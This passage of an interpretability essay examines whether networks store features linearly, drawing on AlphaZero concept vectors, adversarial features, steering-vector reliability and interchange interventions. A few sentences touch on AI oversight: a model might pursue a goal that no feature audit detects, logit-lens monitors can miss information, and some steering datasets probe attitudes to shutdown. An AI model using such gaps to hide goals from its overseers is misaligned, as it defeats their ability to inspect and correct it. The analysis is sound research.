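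Other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games and improved much less. In the examples shown, the concept-trained students made 50 passes through a small set of prototypes and reached a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 iterations of self-play. This stage removed 97.6% of the vectors. The result is a little weaker because students trained on prototypes also did better than the other students on random positions, so some of the gain may come from prototypes being more instructive in general rather than from one idea they share.

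The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran the network on positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and counted how many dimensions each set of activations spanned. In the final layer of the network's main body the counts were 8,269 for AlphaZero and 7,857 for people, and in the layer that chooses moves they were 6,771 and 6,544. The raw positions showed no such gap (728 and 730). For each vector, they then measured how well the $k$ main directions from each set could rebuild it:

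$$\min_{\beta} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^{\text{human}} \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^{\text{AZ}} \Big\rVert^2.$$

They kept a vector only if this score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors. Out of 1,000 vectors, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both. The novelty score is probably biased somewhat towards AlphaZero, since the vectors came from its games. People may also understand an idea that is missing from human games but never have had the chance to play it.

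### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles from the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

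| Grandmaster | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, and the overall success rate rose from 25% to 47%. Performance went up on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which is about right. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that error looks too small. The total gain was 11 puzzles, from eight rises, three ties and two falls. Whatever the individual changes were, the ordinary standard error must be at least 0.32. Unless they calculated it in some other way, the average gain is at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than the seven implied by their reported error.

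Schut and colleagues point out that seeing AlphaZero's solutions could also have primed the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general, although top players do that anyway. Unlike the student networks, the grandmasters had no comparison group that learned from random positions. Only one player studied each concept, so the results can't distinguish a hard set of puzzles from an unteachable concept or a bad day.

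### Uninterpretable to whom?

It is still hard to say what the concepts are. In one puzzle, a grandmaster made the natural move of developing a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, provoking Black to advance a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White stands better after this sacrifice if Black's pawn is on h6, but is lost if it isn't. In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of White's king.

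Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes. They acknowledge that it may not be clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards, so he or she had apparently learned to apply some of it even though no one could define it well.

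These vectors are the clearest candidates so far for linear features that were uninterpretable when researchers found them. Schut and colleagues located and tested them without a human label, and people gained some understanding of them later. Whether a feature is uninterpretable therefore depends on who is examining it and when. The same vector may be opaque to a club player, partly clear to a world champion after a few hours of study, and clear to many more people once someone explains it well. An experiment can show that particular people using particular methods haven't yet interpreted a feature, but it can't show that nobody ever will.

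This makes one option in the commenter's dilemma under Smith's post, a true hypothesis with uninterpretable features, more than a logical possibility. Networks plausibly do have directions that people have no name for. A researcher who trained probes for standard chess concepts, such as king safety and material, would have found none that matched these directions.

One limit of this case is that there is no direct evidence that the network uses the new vectors. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023), includes a test that amplifies concept vectors inside the network, but the main test covers concepts with human labels, not the newly discovered ones. The evidence for the new concepts is that another network can learn something from the positions their vectors select. A vector could pass that test by picking out positions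 where AlphaZero does something clever, even if AlphaZero never uses that direction.

The method is also limited because it searches only for vectors. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overlooked concepts with non-linear representations. If AlphaZero stored half of its chess knowledge in some non-linear form, the study would have produced the same results. The study therefore supports the weak LRH but cannot test the strong one.

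### Image features that people cannot see

Unlike the pieces on a chessboard, some features that image classifiers use are imperceptible to people. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues gave the best-known evidence in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). An adversarial example is an image changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues argued that the classifier was responding to real patterns, whereas many researchers had regarded such errors as glitches.

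They treat a feature as a function $f$ that gives a number for each image $x$, with labels $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst possible small change $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y\, f(x + \delta)\Big] > 0.$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" shows that such features exist with an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers altered each training image very slightly until a trained classifier assigned it to the next class on the list, then changed its label to match. A dog was relabeled "frog", although it still looked like a dog. Every label in the new training set looked wrong to a person.

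A new classifier trained on these images was right on 43.7% of ordinary, correctly labelled test photographs. Guessing would give 10%, and a classifier that learned from the visible content of the training images would have called dogs frogs. So the tiny changes must have carried patterns that go with frogs in natural photographs. When Ilyas and colleagues chose the new labels at random, accuracy was 63.3%.

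This experiment shows, without interpreting anything, that a network can depend on predictive variables that mean nothing to people. It is weaker evidence about how the network represents those variables. The last layer of a classifier, like that of a language model, is built so that anything influencing the answer does so along a direction. The experiment does not address how earlier layers store these patterns. The features are also imperceptible, which does not make them impossible to describe. Someone who enlarged and studied the changes might find that some are fine textures with a simple mathematical form.

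### Directions a model can put into words

With language models, the model itself can serve as the observer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic investigated which internal directions a model can turn into words. They measured how a small change to an activation $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, affects the model's final-layer activations at that position and all later ones. Then they averaged over 1,000 texts:

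$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Hernandez and colleagues used the same kind of averaged derivative for single relations such as "plays the instrument". Here, multiplying $J_\ell$ by the model's output matrix gives one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. Moving an activation along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely to say "spider", either immediately or later in the text. Averaging over many texts removes effects specific to any one text.

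Gurnee and colleagues then measured how much of a concept's representation consists of such word directions. They recorded the model's activation when a user asked it to talk about a concept, subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, and reconstructed the resulting vector as closely as they could from 16 word directions. The reconstruction typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance.

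That small part had most of the effect on what the model reported. In one test, they told the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the word part of the concept vector for that of another item put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the other part, rescaled to the same size.

The word directions also mattered for unstated reasoning steps. To answer how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model must first identify the animal as a spider. Swapping the directions for "spider" and "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 90 such questions, swapping the word part of the intermediate concept produced the corresponding new answer 61% of the time. Swapping the rest did so 28% of the time, or 6% when the researchers held the word part fixed.

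Other information affects the output without passing through word directions. When the model continues a passage with lines of a fixed width, it must track each line's length. In that task, numbers almost never appeared among the active word directions, and replacing every number in the forties with the corresponding one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65.

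The remaining 93% of the variance includes concepts that people can understand, so it is not the share of a language model's representations that is uninterpretable. The method covers only concepts that fit in a single token, which leaves out any that need a phrase. Variance also depends on how large the activations are and does not count features. And people can understand some concepts that the model does not put into words, such as the length of a line, which the model can track in a form that its vocabulary does not capture.

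The finding weakens one explanation for a failed search, which is that a variable must be absent if the model cannot report it. The model may use such a variable all the time, as with line lengths, and a researcher who relied on the model's account would miss it. But the concept vectors in these experiments are averages of activations, so they are directions by construction. The results leave open whether what the model does not report is a sum of further directions or has some other structure.

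### Knowing a better move without representing the reason

So far, the network has stored something that we lack a description for. Smith's post raises the possibility that a network can know something without storing any representation of it for us to describe. He also uses AlphaZero as his example, and he got the idea from a talk by Lisa Schut. The argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose essay *Styles of Mental Representation* attacks the principle that a system can compute only with what it explicitly represents. A cell in a spreadsheet is an explicit representation, because a specific part of the system stands for a specific thing. Dennett calls knowledge *tacit* if it exists only in how the whole system is disposed to behave.

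Smith's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AlphaZero plays move A instead of move B, and A is much stronger. In some sense, then, it knows that A is better.
2. Sometimes the network's evaluation of the position already contains this knowledge. At other times the choice comes from a search 200 moves deep, in which the positions after A turned out better on average than those after B.
3. Some variable must record the decision, since the program goes on to play A. There may be no variable for the reasons.
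4. The knowledge that led to the choice is then tacit, and a complete list of the program's internal variables would not contain it.

He adds that explicit representation has to stop somewhere. A program could look up the rule for how a knight moves, but something must then apply that rule. If applying each rule required another stored rule, the program would never move. At some level, a system must act correctly without consulting a rule. Smith also gives the example of bacteria, which pursue reproductive success quite effectively through many separate behaviours without representing that goal anywhere.

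Step 3 depends on what counts as a reason. Suppose a simple program looks two moves ahead. Move A allows replies that leave the program with a score of 3 or 5, and move B allows replies that leave it with 9 or 1. The program assumes its opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, so it scores A at 3 and B at 1 and plays A. One of its variables records that B has a reply worth only 1, which is a decent reason to avoid B. If the program searched millions of positions, it would still compute a score for each, but a person asking for the reason would probably want something like "B weakens the king", and nothing in the calculation has to correspond to that.

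Even if we grant step 3, the argument does not refute the strong LRH. That hypothesis covers only variables the network uses, and if the program has no variable for the reason, there is no feature to store. The onion networks were a counterexample because they had to store the third symbol somewhere.

A second, simpler reason is that AlphaZero's search is an ordinary program outside the neural network, and its records of which moves it has tried are not activations. Smith says he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights, and offers the chess case as a clear proof that tacit computation exists. But even if a network ran such a search in its layers, it could store every position and score along a direction. The strong LRH would then be true, even though the list of directions would still omit the reason for a move.

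The argument does weaken the plan to make a system safe by listing its features and checking each one. A model might act as if it had a goal without representing that goal in any direction or non-linear code. A researcher who found no representation of the goal might then wrongly conclude that the model didn't have it. The argument would refute the strong LRH if a feature were defined as anything the model knows, but the strong LRH would then be a claim about all knowledge, which is much less plausible to begin with.

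The boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge can also shift as a network learns. DeepMind trained AlphaZero's network to predict the moves that its own search favoured, so a plan that only a long search could find early in training may later be one that the network can produce without a long search. The concept vectors that Schut and colleagues found are candidates for this kind of knowledge, because they are directions in the network identified using the moves the search favoured. In at least some cases, then, part of the reason for a plan may have a representation.

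Readers of Smith's post asked how to make the distinction between tacit and explicit representation precise. One suggested building a toy network that represents something only tacitly, and thought that the goals of AI agents might also be tacit, which would make them much harder to study. Another proposed a formal measure, the statistical query dimension, which describes how hard a function is to learn from certain statistics of its data. Smith replied that this measures the difficulty of a task, whereas tacit and explicit describe an implementation. For example, a program could rank the same chess moves with a rule, a search, or a neural network. He thought the rule was explicit and the search perhaps more tacit, and he was unsure about the neural network. He added that stronger versions of the LRH more or less assume that the network is secretly explicit.

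A third reader asked whether the multilayer perceptrons in a transformer, which apply a non-linear function between two linear maps, were already obvious examples of mechanisms that do not work with directions. Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward interpretation. *Toy Models of Superposition* had encouraged a different one, in which these layers approximately manipulate directions and whatever doesn't fit behaves like noise. The reader pointed out that variables can be stored linearly however non-linear the steps between them are, and that if those steps are very non-linear, the hypothesis is a weak claim. A chess network could represent "the king is exposed" along one direction and "sacrifice the queen" along another, and a researcher who had found both would still have to work out how the network computes the second from the first.

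## Steering vectors that work on some inputs and fail on others

Schut and colleagues did not test whether AlphaZero uses their new chess vectors. The usual test is steering, which often works on average in language models. On many individual inputs, though, the vector does little or has the opposite of the intended effect. Such failures led the commenter under Smith's post to doubt the strong LRH.

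### Building and scoring a steering vector

A common recipe, contrastive activation addition, starts from multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a behaviour and the other does not. A question about short-sightedness, for example, offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. The researcher runs the model on the question followed by the letter of the short-sighted answer, then on the same question followed by the other letter, and records the activation at the letter each time. If $a(x, y^+)$ and $a(x, y^-)$ are the two activations at a chosen layer, the steering vector is their average difference over a set of questions $D$:

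$$v = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,\, y^+,\, y^-) \in D} \big[a(x, y^+) - a(x, y^-)\big].$$

To steer the model on a new question, the researcher adds $\lambda v$ to the activation at that layer, where $\lambda$ sets the strength.

Averaging over pairs of answers should cancel differences unrelated to the behaviour. Suppose two pairs have the differences $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$. Their average is $(2, 0)$, which points in roughly the same direction as both. If the differences are instead $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$, the average is only $(1, 0)$. These differences are as long as the first two, but they mostly cancel, and the resulting vector resembles neither.

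*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, by Tan, Chanin and colleagues, tested this recipe on 40 datasets with two chat models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Most of the datasets came from a collection of questions that a language model wrote about a model's opinions, personality and attitudes to matters such as being shut down. The researchers kept half of each dataset for testing.

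Their measure uses logits, the scores a model gives to possible next words before it turns them into probabilities. They subtracted the logit of the non-matching answer from the logit of the matching one, repeated this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line to the results. Its slope is the *steerability*. With a slope of 1, each extra unit of strength multiplies the odds of the matching answer by about 2.7. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour.

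### Reversed effects and new prompts

Steerability varied widely between datasets and between questions in the same dataset. In the datasets where steering worked best, most questions had positive slopes clustered around one value. Where it worked worst, the slopes often fell into two groups, sometimes on opposite sides of zero. In several datasets, the vector had the opposite effect on almost half of the questions. An average can hide this. For example, if 55% of questions have a slope of 1 and 45% have a slope of −1, the average is 0.1.

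Some of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had balanced the data so that "A" and "B" matched the behaviour equally often, as did "Yes" and "No". Yet in one dataset the vector worked better when the matching answer was "B", and in another when it was "A". Balancing keeps the letter out of the average difference, but the vector's effect can still depend on which letter the model has to produce. These format effects explained a large part of the variation in some datasets and little in others.

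The datasets that were hard to steer in one model were mostly hard to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The difficulty therefore seems to depend more on the questions than on the model, though both models might also represent these behaviours similarly.

Tan and colleagues also tested vectors from neutral prompts on prompts with an added instruction, such as one telling the model that it believes humans are watching it. Steering tended to work well on the same datasets with and without the instruction (the rank correlation was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), but the effects were weaker on average with it. Vectors also tended, though only weakly, to carry over less well when the instruction changed the model's unsteered answers more, which is a problem for anyone who wants to steer a model towards something it does not normally do.

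Transfer to new prompts is a better test of the LRH than success on familiar ones. If $f$ is the logit difference as a smooth function of the activation $h$, then for small $\lambda$

$$f(h + \lambda v) \approx f(h) + \lambda\, \nabla f(h)^\top v.$$

Near any single activation, some direction will raise the logit difference, however the network stores its variables. The LRH makes the stronger prediction that one direction works in every context. Tan and colleagues make this distinction and add that poor transfer would not refute the hypothesis, because the linear features might be ones that people can't interpret or that this method can't extract.

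### From a failed vector to the strong hypothesis

Written out in full, the argument from failed steering to a false strong LRH needs four assumptions:

1. The model stores all, or the vast majority, of its features along directions.
2. The concept in the dataset, such as short-sightedness, is one of those features.
3. The average difference recovers its direction.
4. Adding that direction, at the layer and strengths tested, increases the behaviour on nearly every input.

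Together, these four assumptions imply that steering will work, so when it fails, at least one is wrong. The failure is evidence against the first only to the extent that the other three are well supported.

Some invented numbers give a sense of how weak that evidence can be. Suppose a researcher is 80% confident that a model stores a certain concept linearly. She expects half of all linear concepts to steer badly anyway, because of poor data and similar problems, and 90% of the remaining concepts to steer badly. After a failure her confidence should fall to

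$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.69.$$

Even this overstates the case against the strong LRH, because the non-linear concepts include those for which the model has no feature, and the hypothesis does not apply to those.

At least six ordinary problems would produce the same failure, and each calls for a different check:

| Possible cause | Check |
| --- | --- |
| The vector is a poor estimate of the direction | Compute it from separate halves of the data and from differently worded prompts, then compare the results |
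| The direction is at another layer | Repeat the experiment at every layer |
| The dataset mixes several features | Group the pairs by the direction of their differences and build one vector per group |
| The concept matches no feature | See whether a probe trained on one kind of question predicts the model's behaviour on other kinds |
| The push takes activations outside their usual range | See whether the effect has the right sign at very small strengths, and compare steered activations with natural ones |
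| A probe can read the direction, but the model does not use it | Remove or swap the direction in ordinary runs and see whether the answers change |

Tan and colleagues ran two of these checks. They repeated the search over layers for the datasets that steered worst, and the best layer stayed the same for almost all of them. They also tried other ranges of steering strength and found the same overall pattern. So the wrong layer and the wrong strength are unlikely to explain most of the failures, although they steered only one layer at a time. Steering in a straight line can also fail partway, as with the weekdays. Tan and colleagues left open whether the datasets were too small or of poor quality, whether they mixed several behaviours, and whether the model represents some behaviours non-linearly.

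The hardest cause to check is that the concept matches no feature in the model. One of the datasets measures a desire to create allies. A model with 7 billion parameters might have no variable for wanting allies and answer those questions from the tone of each statement, whether it mentions other people, and whether a helpful assistant would say it. Each of these cues could be a direction. A probe that carries over to new kinds of question would suggest that the model has the feature, but as the Othello case showed, a probe can also compute a concept from other features. If the probe doesn't carry over, the model may lack the feature or the probe may have been too weak.

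### Which pairs make a good vector

Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025, posted online in February 2026), looked for properties of the training pairs that predict whether steering succeeds. He used Llama-2-7b-Chat and 36 datasets of the same kind, with 250 training pairs for each vector and 500 test questions. The vector had the opposite of its intended effect on 3% to 50% of questions, depending on the dataset. In the six datasets where steering worked best, it raised the logit difference by 2.1 to 3.2 on average, which multiplies the odds of the matching answer by 8 to 23. In the six where it worked worst, the effect was reversed on about half of the questions.

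Two properties predicted these differences. The first is how closely the individual differences agree in direction with their average. Braun measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. The second is how well the activations for the two kinds of answer separate along the steering direction. For this he used

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}},$$

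where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of each group's projections. Datasets with higher agreement or a higher $d'$ had larger effects and fewer reversals.

The ratio of a typical difference's length to the steering vector's length shows how large the disagreement is. This ratio was about two in the most steerable datasets and more than four in the least steerable. Because the differences within a dataset have similar lengths, their average cosine with the steering vector is roughly one divided by this ratio. That gives about 0.5 for the best datasets, an angle of about 60 degrees, and less than about 0.25 for the worst, an angle of more than about 75 degrees. So even when steering works well, the vector only roughly summarizes pairs that differ in many other ways.

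Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. That may be true, but low agreement among the activation differences between paired answers does not show that the representation is non-linear. The differences would point in equally varied directions if the model stored the behaviour along a single direction but the two answers in each pair also differed in topic, tone and length, each with its own direction.

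Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested almost exactly this situation. They built artificial activations as sums of fixed vectors, one for the target feature and the rest for unrelated features, so the target was linear by construction. They then computed a steering vector in the usual way and calculated a signal-to-noise ratio,

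$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_-)},$$

which divides the squared length of the vector by the total spread within the two groups of activations. This ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the computed vector matched the true direction. On real data, covering six newer models and 38 datasets, the same ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability. Poor separation can therefore be a sign of a badly estimated vector for a linear feature.

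Chance error seems too small to make the vectors in the real datasets bad estimates. When the individual differences are four times as long as their average, the total variance around the average is about $4^2 - 1 = 15$ times the squared length of the vector. Averaging 250 pairs divides this by 250, which leaves an error about a quarter as long as the vector, or an angle of roughly 14 degrees. Braun also found that, for most datasets, vectors from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with vectors from 500, so adding more pairs would not help much. Systematic errors are harder to rule out, because they do not shrink with more data. If the short-sighted answers in a dataset also tend to be more cheerful, the average will include cheerfulness however many pairs go into it.

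Braun's comparison of prompts makes such errors more plausible. He built vectors from seven types of prompt, some with instructions or worked examples, and the cosines between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.07 are 86 degrees apart, so if the model has a direction for the behaviour, at least one of them is 43 degrees or more from it. Yet no prompt type was consistently better than the others, and datasets that gave poor steering with one type usually did so with the rest. The standard recipe records activations just after the model has read an answer but adds the vector just before the model gives one. Three of the prompt types avoid this mismatch and did no better. Braun takes the seven vectors to be different linear approximations of the same non-linear representation. They could equally be one linear feature mixed with different amounts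 of whatever else each prompt changes.

He also thought it unlikely that the cause was several groups in the data, because the distribution of the differences' lengths has a single peak in every dataset. But differences from separate groups can point in different directions and still have the same length, as $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$ do in the earlier example. The check in the table, which uses one vector for each group of similar differences, would be more informative.

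Braun also found that in datasets that steered badly, the two kinds of activation overlapped along the steering vector but hardly overlapped along another direction, which he found by training a linear classifier. This would support the linear view if the second direction also separated new pairs, but Braun measured the overlap on the same 1,000 activations he had used for training. Each activation has 4,096 numbers, so by Cover's count the classifier could have separated them under almost any labels.

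Braun writes in his thesis that the strong LRH is "almost certainly false" for transformer-based language models. He says this in the background chapter and bases it on earlier work, such as the onion networks and the circular features, not on his steering experiments. The version he rejects is also stricter than Smith's, since it requires all features to be directions that keep their meaning in every context, scale smoothly and never overlap. Superposition alone would violate the last condition, so one can reject this version and still accept the strong LRH as Smith stated it. Braun acknowledges that his results are correlations from one model and one steering method, and that agreement between pairs and successful steering may share a cause.

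### What a working vector establishes

Successful steering shows that adding a vector is enough to change a behaviour on the inputs and at the strengths tested, but not that the model normally uses that direction to produce the behaviour.

Goldman-Wetzler and Turner reported more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that each made a model write code. A model is unlikely to have 800 separate features for writing code, so most of these vectors probably work through a mechanism the model doesn't usually use. To show that a model uses a direction, researchers have to intervene on the activations it ordinarily produces. They can remove the direction from those activations, or copy its value from one run to another, and check whether the behaviour changes as they predicted.

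A working vector also doesn't prove that the feature has a linear format, since in the onion illustration a fixed vector could edit a symbol that no linear probe could read. Successful vectors, however many, support only the weak LRH, because researchers choose which concepts to steer, usually ones with names and clear opposites. Even a 100% success rate would provide little evidence about the features that nobody thought to test.

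### Steering towards answers that decoders cannot read

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) found that steering often worked where the answer could not be read from the model's activations. Nadaf had expected steering to fail wherever the activations did not contain the answer. The result conflicts with the idea that steering works by moving activations along directions that carry readable information, because the relevant information should then be readable wherever steering succeeds.

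The study used *function vectors*, which make a model perform a task without being shown how. For a task such as naming a country's capital, Nadaf averaged the final-position activations over 15 prompts that contained worked examples and subtracted the average over 15 prompts that did not:

$$v_{\text{task}} = \mathbb{E}\big[h^{\text{examples}}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[h^{\text{no examples}}\big].$$

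He tested 12 tasks on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, for a total of 72 combinations of model and task. He counted steering as successful for a combination if accuracy was above 10% at the best layer and strength, a low bar that 68 combinations passed. In the most striking case, a vector added at layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B reached 88% accuracy on capitals, and the average over eight wordings of the question was 67%.

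He then tried to read the answers from activations that had not been steered, with three decoders of increasing power:

- The *logit lens* applies the model's own final step to an earlier layer, as if the model had to answer at that point. It needs no training. Nadaf counted an answer as readable in a cell if the correct word's first token was among the ten highest-scoring tokens more than 10% of the time.
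- The *tuned lens* first corrects for differences between layers. In Nadaf's version it rescales and shifts each number in the activation separately.
- The non-linear probe is a small network trained to predict the answer. It had to work on inputs it had not seen, and to do better than a control probe trained on shuffled labels.

| First decoder to read the answer | Cells |
| --- | --- |
| Logit lens | 61 |
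| Tuned lens | 1 |
| Non-linear probe | 5 |
| None of the three | 5 |

Steering failed in one of the 11 cells that the logit lens missed, and Nadaf lists another (first letters of words, on the instruction-tuned Llama) under both the tuned lens and the non-linear probe. The last ten cells in the table therefore differ from the ten in which steering worked and the logit lens did not, though nine cells appear to be in both groups.

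These cells do show that a failed logit lens is poor evidence that a model lacks information. On one version of Gemma, the lens found the first letter of a word 8% of the time, while the non-linear probe found it 91% of the time, compared with 35% for the control. Anyone who monitors a model only through the logit lens could miss such information, as well as the effect of a steering vector.

These results do not show that the information is non-linear. Nadaf calls it non-linear in the five cells that only the non-linear probe could read, but his sequence of decoders does not include an ordinary trained linear probe. Suppose the model's output step reads only the first number of a two-number activation, and the answer is in the second. The logit lens will miss the answer, and so will the tuned lens, because rescaling and shifting each number separately cannot move information from one to the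 other. A linear probe could simply read the second number. Until someone trains one, these five cells are compatible with the strong LRH.

The five cells that no decoder could read are even weaker evidence. Three of them involve the colours of objects. Common colours are so few that a probe can do well on a top-ten measure by always listing the same ones, and the control probes scored 88% to 99% on this task. With control scores that high, the test could hardly have detected colour information even if it was there. The fourth cell involves synonyms, and its probe trained on about 70 words and could not learn to produce an answer that never appeared among them. The fifth involves first letters on the base version of Llama.

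Steering and decoding were also scored differently. A steered answer counted if the right word appeared anywhere in the few generated tokens, but the lens had to find the word's first token. The steering rule is especially loose for first letters, since a model that repeated the word would pass. On Llama, the lens did best on capitals at layer 32, the last layer, where it reproduces the model's own output. It scored only 5.6% there, so the unsteered model rarely ranked the expected token in its top ten. The vector may have caused later layers to compute an answer that was not there before. This seems to have happened with colours on the instruction-tuned Mistral, one of the five unreadable cells, where the logit lens found the answer 1% of the time before steering and 92% of the time after it. On Llama, though, the lens found capitals at most 8% of the time even after steering.

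A mismatch between steering and decoding can also be expected for a simpler reason. The same vector has to produce "Paris" for France and "Rome" for Italy, so it can't be the direction for either answer. It more plausibly sets a variable such as "name the capital". Nadaf also favours this reading. When he applied the logit lens to the vectors themselves, at most 3.5% of the top 50 tokens, averaged over tasks, were correct answers. The decoders therefore tested for a different variable from the one the vector changes, as the first Othello probes did when they tested for black and white. A test of the LRH here would train a linear probe to identify the task the model is about to perform, evaluate the probe on wordings it was not trained on, and then check whether changing its reading changes the task.

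## Randomly initialised networks that appear to run any algorithm

To test whether a model uses a variable, researchers can copy the variable's value from one run into another and check whether the output changes as it should. They must also specify which part of the activation holds the variable. If they use a flexible enough function to find it, the test can succeed even on an untrained network.

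### Swapping one variable between two runs

Geiger and colleagues describe a network small enough to check by hand. It reads two pairs of numbers, here all 0 or 1. It should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one pair matches. Its first layer computes

$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \max(0, x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \max(0, x_4 - x_3).$$

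With $a = h_1 + h_2$ and $b = h_3 + h_4$, the remaining layers compute

$$y = \max\big(0,\; |a - b| - 0.99(a + b)\big),$$

where $y = 0$ means "yes" and anything above 0 means "no".

Suppose a researcher thinks the network runs an algorithm that checks whether the first pair matches, checks whether the second pair matches, and then compares the two results. She also thinks $h_1$ and $h_2$ together hold the first result. To test this, she runs the network on a *base* input and a *source* input, copies $h_1$ and $h_2$ from the source run into the base run, and then runs the later layers. This is called an *interchange intervention*.

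| Run | First pair | Second pair | $(h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4)$ | $y$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base: 1, 1, 1, 0 | match | differ | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.01 (no) |
| Source: 1, 0, 0, 0 | differ | match | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.01 (no) |
| Base with the source's $h_1$ and $h_2$ | differ | differ | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 (yes) |

The algorithm predicts "yes" for the last row, since neither pair now matches, and the network also outputs "yes". Neither original run gave that answer, so the swap can't have simply copied the source's output. A wrong hypothesis would fail on some inputs. For example, if the researcher thought $h_1$ alone held the result and used the source 0, 1, 0, 0, she would copy a 0 over a 0 and the network's answer would stay "no".

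*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of these swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts, measured on pairs of inputs kept for testing. This task has only two possible answers, so guessing scores about 50%.

Real networks rarely keep a variable in its own set of neurons. Researchers therefore apply an alignment map $\phi$ to the activation, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and apply the inverse map to get an activation back. The map must be reversible, and in the simplest case it is a rotation. Suppose a two-number activation stores the variable in the sum of its numbers and something else in their difference. The base $(3, 1)$ has sum 4 and difference 2, and the source $(1, 5)$ has sum 6 and difference −4. Replacing the base's sum with the source's gives sum 6 and difference 2, which is the activation $(4, 2)$.

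*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns the rotation by gradient descent. The researcher first decides how many coordinates each variable gets. Training then adjusts the rotation so that the network's output after each swap moves closer to the algorithm's answer, while the network's own weights stay fixed. Using a rotation amounts to assuming that each variable has its own linear subspace, but the general theory, causal abstraction, allows any reversible map.

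### A map that does the work itself

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom makes the test empty. If the map can be arbitrarily non-linear, then any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
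- At every layer, for each possible answer, some activation makes the network give it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron per layer left over.
- The network already solves the task.

The proof relies on the fact that there are vastly more real numbers than inputs. Suppose the map sends input A's activation to $(0.1, 0.1)$ and input B's to $(0.2, 0.2)$. Either coordinate alone then identifies the input. Replacing A's first coordinate with B's gives $(0.2, 0.1)$, which no input produces naturally. This pair identifies both inputs and which coordinate came from each, which is enough to work out what the algorithm would output after the swap. The inverse map can then send $(0.2, 0.1)$ to any unused activation from which the network produces that output. The third assumption guarantees that such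 an activation exists.

Such a map is a lookup table that determines the algorithm's output and then makes the network produce it. Because the map already contains the algorithm, the network need not implement it.

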